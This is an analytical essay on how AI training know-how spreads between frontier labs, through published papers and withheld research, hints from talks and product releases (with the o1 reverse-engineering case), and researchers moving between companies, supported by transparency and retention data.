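In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that the top three developers would publish less in future. OpenAI did so within months. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave test scores and described safety work, but omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the compute, the data and the training method, citing both competition and safety. The report still disclosed that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. Knowing that such forecasts can work is useful to a rival deciding whether to pay for a very large training run.

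Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules more gradually. The Financial Times reported on them in April 2025 after talking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's description of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review in which researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a six-month embargo preserves a 1.7-fold advantage as long as nobody else discovers the same methods.

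The broadest measure of openness is an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use.

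The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But scores fell for all six companies whose changes Wan and colleagues list: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and the French company Mistral by 37. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The highest score in the index's history, 95, went to IBM, which does not compete at the frontier and so has less to lose from disclosure.

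The index is a rather imprecise measure of how much know-how leaks. Only 34 of its 100 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, and some of those cover topics such as energy use. A company can also earn points for explaining its usage policy, which helps the public but gives competitors no information about training.

### Detailed reports from Chinese labs

DeepSeek's score on the index shows how much openness to the public can differ from openness to engineers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all release weights, yet they average 30 points. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, average about 40. The index scored DeepSeek on R1 and OpenAI on o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Someone who wanted to build a reasoning model would have learned far more from the R1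 paper than from anything OpenAI had released about o3.

DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in January 2025, described the model's training step by step. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training reinforces the patterns that led to the successful ones. For mathematics and programming, simple rules checked whether the answers were right. The paper also described two approaches that the team had tried and abandoned, which companies normally keep secret. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published a report on the underlying model, V3, which said that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours and explained how the company used low-precision arithmetic and divided the work among its chips. In July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a change to its optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's weights, that had kept the training of its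 trillion-parameter Kimi K2 stable.

These reports include much of what American labs now leave out, but not everything needed to reproduce a model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If data matters more than model recipes, as Patel and Han's experiments suggested, the labs that publish most freely may still be withholding the more valuable information.

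*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual commercial reasons for companies to publish research. Papers impress investors and customers, attract recruits and prevent competitors from patenting the same idea. A company that sells some other product can also profit when more people use its methods. The usual reason to withhold research is to keep rivals from benefiting, but this matters less to a company that is behind, because it has a smaller lead to protect.

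The leading labs can also read Chinese labs' technical reports, and with more chips they may gain more from any technique that works best in large training runs. Chinese openness therefore need not change which lab is ahead, though it does help developers with moderate resources catch up sooner. American export controls generally exempt published research, so they would not stop an American lab from publishing its own methods in response.

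### Whether withholding works

The argument for withholding papers is that it delays other developers. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, six months would have passed (with an interval of one to 18 months) before anyone else discovered either an equally capable model or the scaling laws behind it. Short delays in publication may also help. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes these delays slowed other developers significantly but does not estimate by how much.

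*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* recommends that governments use the extra time before a dangerous capability spreads to assess it and prepare. But falling training costs shorten that time in any case. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

Other labs may also publish what the leader keeps secret. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, all it said about the training was that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that gave comparable results. Outsiders don't know whether the two methods are the same, but that hardly matters to a lab trying to catch up, because it needs only one method that works.

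The o1 case may not generalise, because OpenAI had told everyone which general approach to try, and answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically. Known cases are also skewed towards failures of secrecy, which show up in published papers, because outsiders may never learn that a successfully guarded method existed. The gap between open and closed models sets a rough limit on how much of a lead all the leaders' secrets together provide. Mozilla puts the gap at about four months, though it also reflects differences in compute and everything that followers obtain through other channels.

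A leading lab can keep a result from spreading only if every other lab able to do the same work also withholds it. OpenAI faced this problem when it delayed publishing GPT-3. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that the delay was only months and "doesn't really count", and described the strain of waiting while a competitor might publish first. In 2022, Cottier suggested that developers discuss in private which insights to hold back, and gave a 20% chance that such talks would lead them to publish one fewer major insight a year. The leading developers then were Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Today an agreement would need to include Chinese companies that gain from publishing.

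Withholding also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the labs say about their models. Former DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing such findings would have helped customers and regulators more than people building models. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much a high score reflects memorised answers.

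Universities can do little to fill the gap. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, academic labs produced around 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, so academics mostly study what companies choose to release. For example, academics took up the language model BERT after Google released it in 2018, and the number of papers studying BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

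Some of this scrutiny would do the labs very little harm. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks them to publish the compute used to train each model. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for these figures. A rival could use the figures to compare its own efficiency with the leader's, but would not learn from them how to improve.

The effect of publication restrictions on recruiting is harder to measure. Researchers build their reputations on papers, so they lose some standing in their field when their lab blocks publication. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies have other ways to attract academics, including salaries, computing resources and private datasets. The leading labs have plenty of all three. Even so, a strict publication policy could backfire if it drives some researchers out, because they would take their knowledge of the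 blocked papers with them.

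## Talks, gossip and what a released product reveals

A lab that stops publishing its methods still employs people who give talks, appear on podcasts, post online and have friends at rival companies. Informal disclosure is know-how that gets out through what these people say and write. Sometimes the lab approves, as when it sends researchers to an interview to promote a new model. At other times somebody is careless. For example, an engineer may say too much over dinner, or a recruiter may advertise for specialists in a technique the company has never admitted using.

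Such remarks seldom include settings, code or data, but they can still save a follower months by showing it where not to look.

### What a hint is worth

Suppose a follower wants to match a rival's result and can think of ten methods that might do it. Only one works, all ten look equally likely, and each takes a month to test. Testing them one at a time, the follower will succeed after 5.5 months on average and ten at worst. Then a researcher from the leading lab makes a remark in a talk that rules out eight of the ten without identifying the one that works. The follower now needs 1.5 months on average, four fewer than before, and two at worst.

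Searching through *N* candidates at one a month takes (*N* + 1)/2 months on average, so a hint that cuts the list to *K* saves (*N* − *K*)/2 months. Picking one option out of ten takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits of information, and the remark supplied 2.3 of them. A sentence can supply that much because the follower already understands all ten methods and only has to choose.

A rich follower could test all ten methods at once and finish in a month with or without the hint. The hint would still save the follower the cost of eight experiments, which matters if each one is a large training run.

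Hints can also be wrong. If the working method is among the eight that the follower drops, the follower wastes two months on the other two, goes back to the eight, and succeeds after 6.5 months on average, only a month later than with no hint. On average, the follower gains from any hint that is right more than one time in five. A lab that tries to mislead its rivals won't delay them much if they eventually give up on the false lead.

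### Knowing that it can be done

The example assumes that one of the ten methods works, which a real follower would not know. A follower that sees only a one-in-five chance that any of them works faces an average of 9.1 months of testing and will probably find nothing. Many managers would refuse to fund that. A hint would shorten the search once they had decided to make it, but an existence proof changes their decision, because it shows that a working method exists, though perhaps not one on the follower's list.

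Some existence proofs are more useful to a follower than others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed why people learn from so much less data than AI models do. He called human learning "a proof that it can be done". But people have always learned this way, so a lab can't tell from it whether it could build something similar next year. A rival's product is much better evidence because it runs on chips that the lab can also buy.

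A product's price also gives an upper limit on what the method costs to run, unless the lab is selling at a loss. The product's speed gives some idea of how much computation goes into each answer, and its scores on different tests show where the method does and doesn't help.

### What OpenAI gave away about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o had averaged 12%. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as its method and published two graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. It kept the algorithm, the training problems and the raw reasoning text to itself.

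The graphs may have been the most useful part for a rival, because they showed that the approach worked and that spending more on it would probably bring further gains. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he had wondered whether outsiders would see why the graphs mattered and was surprised by how many did.

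The same interview contained hints like those in the worked example. Brown said the team had long discussed how to get a model to notice a mistake and try another route. When they let it think for longer, as a baseline, the ability emerged almost by itself. His colleague Hunter Lightman said the new method had beaten all the special-purpose systems they had built for mathematics. Neither described an algorithm, but a follower who was building a special-purpose mathematics system, or trying to program self-correction by hand, now had a good reason to stop.

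Outsiders set about reconstructing the rest. Jesse Hoogland's *o1: A Technical Primer* (2024), which builds on a talk by the researchers Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, sets out four possibilities:

- **Guess and check:** the model makes many attempts, and the lab trains it on the ones that reach the right answer.
- **Process rewards:** a second model scores each step of the reasoning, so training can reward good steps.
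- **Search:** the system explores branching lines of reasoning, as game-playing programs do with moves.
- **Learning to correct:** the lab splices wrong attempts and right ones together, and trains the model on the result.

Hoogland wrote that OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". That seems right, although people who read the same clues ruled out different possibilities. Hoogland doubted the last one, since OpenAI's researchers had said that self-correction emerged on its own. Rush considered process rewards the most likely.

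Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the research institute AI2, published *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* in Interconnects four days after the release of o1-preview. He tried to infer the model's design from its price, which was $60 for every million tokens (pieces of words) it wrote. Lambert thought the model was no bigger than GPT-4o, so he reasoned that something other than size had to be using the computing power. He guessed that o1 wrote several candidates for each step and scored them. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which suggested a simpler design, but Lambert suspected this description was incomplete. Within three months, he changed his mind about how o1 worked.

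By December Lambert had come to favour the simpler design. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could produce everything outsiders had seen, without search while the model answers or a score for each step. Lambert complained that OpenAI's messaging had pointed people towards search. If that messaging misled him, one of the best-informed outsiders, it did so for less than three months.

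o1's test scores were a better clue to how it was trained than its price. A reader commenting on Hoogland's primer noticed that o1 had improved most in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and hardly at all in creative writing. The reader inferred that OpenAI had trained it largely on checkable problems. DeepSeek's reasoning model soon showed that training on such problems was enough to produce these gains.

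### How quickly others followed

Moonshot AI released a mathematical reasoning model, K0-math, on 16 November 2024, about nine weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, the model sometimes took needlessly complicated approaches to easy problems. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model a few days later. By early December Lambert could name several more, including Alibaba's QwQ, though he still considered OpenAI's version the most robust by far.

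These early models may not have matched o1. A comment on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) pointed out that o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, that rival models had often disappointed in practice after good test scores, and that nobody knew whether the algorithms were the same. These doubts became harder to sustain after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, an RLHF Book lecture, Lambert calls R1 "a surprisingly fast o1 replication".

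Both companies described how they had done it. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it any worked examples, and the model began producing long chains of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains that Moonshot first fine-tuned its model on worked examples with long chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning. A second round of reinforcement learning, meant to encourage shorter answers, cut the length of its responses to AIME problems by around 20%.

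DeepSeek reported trying and abandoning two approaches, process rewards and tree search, both of which were on the outsiders' list of four. A team that knew OpenAI's recipe would have had less reason to spend time on them, so I take the failures as modest evidence that DeepSeek worked out the details for itself. The differences between the two companies' recipes also suggest this, since they are what one would expect if both had heard the same general idea and neither had heard the particulars.

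Some people suspected that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek denied. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the engineer Lewis Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe was good enough without those outputs. The replication attempts are stronger evidence about what a follower needs than about what DeepSeek did.

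The release of o1 apparently persuaded rivals to build similar models where earlier rumours had not. In November 2023, during OpenAI's leadership crisis, someone told the press about a project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems. More rumours followed in 2024 under the name Strawberry. No rival is known to have launched a comparable model in the ten months between the first report and the release of o1, but several did so within about ten weeks of the release. Nine weeks is very short for a project started from nothing, however, so Moonshot and others may already have been experimenting when o1 came out in September.

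Sutskever has said that o1's reasoning "was not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". If he is right, other labs with moderate resources could test the idea as soon as they believed in it.

### Evidence on loose talk

We know far less about what researchers tell each other in private. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known complaint about leaks in Situational Awareness in June 2024. He wrote that spies didn't need an elaborate operation to learn the labs' secrets: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He said thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. He thought only dozens of people at each lab needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more would need to know the basic idea.

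Aschenbrenner thought loose talk was avoidable. Several people at trading firms had told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms kept their secrets. Their example shows that ambitious, well-paid people can keep quiet about ideas that are easy to explain. But most AI labs have to sell what they build to the public or demonstrate that it works, while a trading firm doesn't have to do either with its strategy.

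The same month, The Washington Times (2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. They described employees working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks and security measures that would worry any professional. To protect their sources, they refused to say which lab had which problem. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment. The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on the investigation, said the findings did not explicitly represent the government's views.

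Both accounts are weak evidence that know-how reached rivals. They describe the labs as they were in mid-2024, and Aschenbrenner and the Harrises were all pressing for tighter security. None of them names a method that got out through conversation, or a follower that used it. A stranger could read something on a laptop in a café, but that doesn't show that anyone did.

The absence of a similar model does not prove that nothing was stolen, since a thief could use what it had taken without revealing it. Yet an insider told Gladstone's investigators about a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the lab's own. Similarly, the reasoning models that appeared soon after o1 do not prove that anyone at OpenAI talked.

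Gossip leaves few records, and the people involved have reasons to misremember it. The speaker may have broken a confidentiality agreement, and the listener would rather take credit for the idea. Even the lab may not know whether something leaked. When people online began asking chatbots how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry", Brown's team worried that someone had leaked the project's code name, but as far as they could tell, it was a coincidence.

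Private remarks occasionally become public. In ChinaTalk's 2025 podcast *The AI Attention War*, Lambert said he had heard from people on OpenAI's reinforcement learning teams that they expected this stage of training to use at least as much compute as pretraining. He did not name them or say whether OpenAI objected. A rival deciding how to divide its chips between the two stages would have found this very useful, and it presumably circulated among researchers before the podcast.

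### What a lab can keep quiet

Prepared remarks are the easiest part to control, because a lab can decide who speaks in public and agree beforehand on what they will leave out. In 2023, for example, while Sutskever was still at OpenAI, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him which ideas would come after generative models, and he answered, "It's hard to be specific." In the 2025 interview he said he had many opinions about how to make models learn as people do, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". His refusal still suggested to listeners that he thought those ideas were worth guarding.

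Private conversation is harder to police because a lab can't monitor what its staff tell their friends. It can share the details with fewer people, which limits what each employee can give away.

Labs find it even harder to keep secrets about a product they sell. OpenAI could hide o1's reasoning text, but Willison points out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers still paid for the hidden tokens. The bill therefore showed them roughly how much the model had written. Customers also need to see the price, the speed and the quality of the answers to decide whether to buy.

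The remaining option is to release nothing. Safe Superintelligence's default plan was to focus on research and release nothing until it was ready. By November 2025 Sutskever had doubts about this plan, partly because he thought people need to see a powerful AI at work to understand what is coming, and that reading an essay about it is no substitute. His company had raised $3 billion and had no product to support, so it could wait. A lab that pays for its chips by selling access to its models has to show everyone, including its rivals, what those models can do.

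## Researchers who change employers

Even if a lab forbids departing researchers to take files, they keep what they have learned to do. Safe Superintelligence released no product for rivals to study but still lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* mentions that move among many others and describes the frontier labs as a single ecosystem, hiring from the same small pool of researchers.

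### What a researcher takes along

Part of what researchers bring to a new employer is judgement about which experiments are worth running. Suppose one idea in twenty still helps at full scale, and each test costs $2 million. A lab that picks ideas at random spends an average of $40 million for each success. A researcher who has watched many tests may spot enough of the bad ideas to raise the success rate to one in five, which cuts the average cost per success to $10 million. The researcher can do this without describing any of the former employer's methods.

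Some of that judgement is memory of what failed. Researchers also take with them the skill of keeping a very large training run going, which they can learn only at the few companies that do such runs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the people who have trained frontier models as a relatively small group.

### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

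Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), the best-known study of skill that travels with people, traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

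Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and five North American ones. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Scientists twice tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

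Rivalry explains some of this. One scientist admitted to telling visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But often the builders did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone then thought unimportant. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. A second British group had filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

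Unlike a laser, a training program can be copied exactly, including settings whose importance its authors never noticed. Meta rebuilt GPT-3 from OpenAI's paper and other people's published code, which is more than any of Collins's laser builders managed with documents. As labs put more of their skill into code, less of it depends on any one person.

Code doesn't fully replace an experienced researcher. It records the methods a lab settled on, but seldom the ones it tried and rejected. When someone runs the code on different chips, or on ten times as many, some settings stop working, and somebody has to know which ones to change. Frontier labs also keep their best code private, so a researcher who leaves without taking it has to rebuild it from memory.

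Collins warned that his case was unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and experimental and few scientists had learned the necessary skills in training. Strong groups could also make substantial progress on their own, since a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Only four of the 12 transfers he mapped involved a person moving for any length of time. The others happened through visits and calls, so an AI lab that keeps all its staff can still lose a good deal of know-how through their friendships.

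### How often people move

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the careers of about 60 prominent people across some 40 organisations. Google's former research group Google Brain was the main training ground between 2013 and 2022, and OpenAI was central to the later moves. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had spent only two to four years at OpenAI. xAI's founders included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the founders of France's Mistral came from DeepMind and Meta.

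The map covers famous people, who may change employers more often than others, and it shows where they worked, not what they passed on. Two larger datasets give a better idea of ordinary turnover. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results for four labs. Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan reports, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

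The third and fourth columns below are calculated from SignalFire's retention rates, assuming that people leave at a steady rate and independently of one another.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied share leaving each year | Chance that at least one of ten people leaves within a year | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 67% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 71% | 2 |
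| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 86% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 89% | 3 |

Even at the lab with the best retention, if ten people share a secret, at least one of them will probably leave within a year. If 50 people share it, the chance is over 99%. Aschenbrenner estimated that dozens of people would know the details of a breakthrough, so a lab can't expect good retention alone to keep those details in-house.

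Researchers often leave together. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues from the AlphaFold team soon followed. This clustering makes a year without any departures more likely than the table implies, but it also means that more know-how leaves when departures do occur.

A higher ratio in the last column doesn't necessarily mean better retention, because the ratio also depends on how many people a lab hires. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 1,000 while the other hires 200, their ratios are ten and two. The ratios also cover different periods, with three labs measured over 2025 and DeepMind over the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in 2023.

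Where researchers go when they leave a lab affects how know-how spreads. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

Neither set of published figures includes a rate for xAI, but co-founder Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI after a year, and co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in July 2025. According to TensorFeed, a minor news site, none of the 11 co-founders remained by April 2026.

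Some researchers now work for several rival labs in quick succession. Luke Metz worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI, left in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines, and rejoined OpenAI in January 2026. By August, Metz was moving to Meta, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). The same month, Axios reported that Lilian Weng had become the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year. Weng was reportedly also returning to OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

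### Moves between the United States and China

When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, their know-how stays within a small group of American companies subject to the same laws. A move to a Chinese lab takes it beyond the reach of American courts and of any agreement among the American labs. A few such moves could matter more to a policy of secrecy than hundreds of moves between labs in San Francisco.

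Zeki found that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was gaining ground in the Asia-Pacific market for AI researchers, where established Western labs had invested little. This suggests stronger local competition for staff, but it does not show that anyone brought an American lab's methods home.

The go-betweens in Collins's study failed to pass on know-how because they had never built the laser themselves. A Chinese lab would presumably learn more, then, from one returning engineer who had helped run a large training job than from a well-connected manager. Laboratories in the study also learned from others across the Atlantic without anyone emigrating. A Scottish university with no useful contacts among the English laboratories got help from Americans who had belonged to the same doctoral group eight or ten years earlier.

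Ties like these give travel limits a drawback for the government that imposes them. If China keeps its researchers at home, they have fewer chances to give away Chinese methods or take jobs abroad, but also fewer chances to learn something on visits. They would still talk to foreign colleagues by phone, with or without the limits.

### Whether hiring transfers capability

A lab that hires well often also has more money and chips, so its progress after a hiring drive may have other causes. Meta in 2025 is the most visible case. Its Llama 4 Maverick model, released that April, scored only 18 on a broad index of AI ability. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, according to Fortune (2026), and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a rebuilt AI team. Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and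 Apple.

Meta's new group released its first model in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it a score of 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta already had plenty of money and chips when it trained Llama 4, so the new staff probably deserve some of the credit.

The researchers Meta hired don't account for the whole jump from 18 to 52. Unlike Llama 4 Maverick, Muse Spark reasons at length before answering, and by then DeepSeek had published a recipe for training reasoning models. Meta had also changed its leadership, organisation and model design. *Life After Llama* notes that Muse Spark was still weak at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself.

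Later scores suggest that the hiring brought Meta close to the frontier, but not all the way. By August 2026 Artificial Analysis had revised its index, and Meta's April model scored 43 on the revised index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put Meta's newest model at 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 61. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57, so Meta's very expensive approach was not the only way to catch up, nor the most successful.

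Economists try to get round the problem of the single case by studying thousands of firms. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI workers, whom they identified by keywords in job titles and descriptions. They matched these records to 3,502 listed companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI workers from other firms. For each company they calculated

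AI pool = sum over source firms of (AI workers as a share of the source's staff × the source's share of the company's AI hires)

If a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 10% of staff work on AI and one from a firm where 2% do, its pool is the weighted average, 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. Wang and colleagues then tested whether companies with larger pools sold more than others in the same industry and year, after controlling for materials, capital, and each company's own AI and other staff.

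The pool's estimated contribution to productivity was small, around 0.5%. Because sales and the pool both enter the equation as logarithms, this implies that a company whose pool doubles sells about 0.35% more.

Better companies may attract recruits from better places, and controlling for industry doesn't rule this out. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for influences on hiring that should not affect sales directly. One was how strictly the recruits' home states enforced non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor. The other was the AI pool of the firms from which a company hired. Using either one also gave positive effects, but the estimates were larger than the originals, so Wang and colleagues relied only on their direction. They acknowledge that it is difficult to prove causation conclusively with such data.

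The study also concludes that recruits bring more know-how from "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management. That would interest a lab considering compartmentalisation, since it suggests that people with narrow jobs carry less away. But the result may largely reflect the size of the firms that recruits came from, because the study measures flatness as employees divided by levels. By that formula, a company with 120,000 staff and 12 levels is a thousand times as flat as a startup with 50 staff and five levels.

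Wang and colleagues' study has little to do with frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so they could appear as sources of recruits but not among the firms whose sales the study measured. Meta and Alphabet were publicly listed, but their sales come mostly from advertising, so a better training method would barely affect them. The data end in 2023, and the pool counts anyone with AI in their job description, regardless of what they know. The study is reasonable evidence that hiring spreads ordinary AI skills among ordinary companies, but it doesn't show whether one researcher can bring a frontier lab's secret to another lab.

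### When a whole team leaves

If know-how depends on several people who are used to working together, a team that moves as a group should transfer more of it than the same people hired one by one. Thinking Machines looked like a good test of this because its founders, according to Fletcher and Khan, included Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief; John Schulman, a pioneer of training with human feedback; and three people who had led parts of the post-training and optimisation of GPT-4o.

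Thinking Machines released its first production model, Inkling, in July 2026, more than a year after Murati founded the company (Ghaffary, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 points, compared with 51 for Meta's model and 60 for the leader. Thinking Machines was selling a model that businesses could adapt for themselves, and did not present it as the strongest available.

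That result is disappointing as a test of whether a team can reach the frontier with the skill its researchers bring, but it is more impressive as evidence that skill moves with them. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and was the best open-weight model from any American lab, though the company that built it had never released a production model before. EleutherAI's volunteers, working from published papers and code, had got no further than 20 billion parameters.

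The test was imperfect. Metz and two other founders returned to OpenAI six months before the release, and Nvidia announced its investment and supply of computing infrastructure only in March 2026. Some of the founders' knowledge was also out of date, since GPT-4o was from the generation before reasoning models.

Anthropic is the opposite case. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and included Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out scaling laws. By August 2026 Anthropic's model led the index. Because OpenAI had already published both pieces of research, the founders' advantage was their experience of training a model as large as GPT-3, rather than their knowledge of the results. Hardly anyone else had that experience at the time, and Cottier found that GPT-3's imitators were short of people who did.

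Anthropic also took more than five years and raised billions of dollars. The two cases suggest that a departing team can take enough know-how with it to build a large modern model, but needs a great deal of compute and time to overtake its former employer.

### Pay and mission

Very high pay has done more to attract researchers than to keep them. Meta reportedly offered packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025, but Axios reports that several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Company shares may keep people longer, particularly before a stock market listing, though the effect presumably weakens once they can sell. Some researchers also expect AI to take over much of their work, which gives them a reason to accept a high offer while they can still get one.

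Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. He said employees were staying anyway. SignalFire published its 80% retention figure in May 2025, before Meta's summer hiring drive, so that figure can't confirm his claim. Zeki's figure of 22 hires for each departure in 2025 fits the claim better, though Anthropic's rapid growth inflates it. Anthropic's success may weaken its advantage in keeping staff. A source told Axios that Amodei now worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

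A sense of mission can also lead researchers to leave. Anthropic exists because a group at OpenAI disagreed with the company's approach to safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, later left with similar complaints and joined Anthropic. People worried about dangerous AI had created another developer able to build it. The same could happen to a cautious lab that fell out with its safety researchers, and even very high pay might not prevent it.

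Other security measures can make it harder to keep researchers. DeepMind's balance of hires and departures worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, thinks the rules may have made it less appealing to researchers. Current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons, including rivals' cash offers, low morale and the shift from open-ended science to products, so the rules may have had little effect by themselves. But if they did contribute, the rules that protected some of DeepMind's papers also helped drive the researchers who wrote them to competitors.

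Frontier labs also have conflicting incentives about whether to stop researchers from moving between them. Each wants to keep its own staff but gains from hiring its rivals' staff. OpenAI can protect its methods by paying a researcher more to stay, or it can spend the same money on hiring a researcher who brings experience from Google. Higher pay across the industry therefore need not reduce the number of moves.

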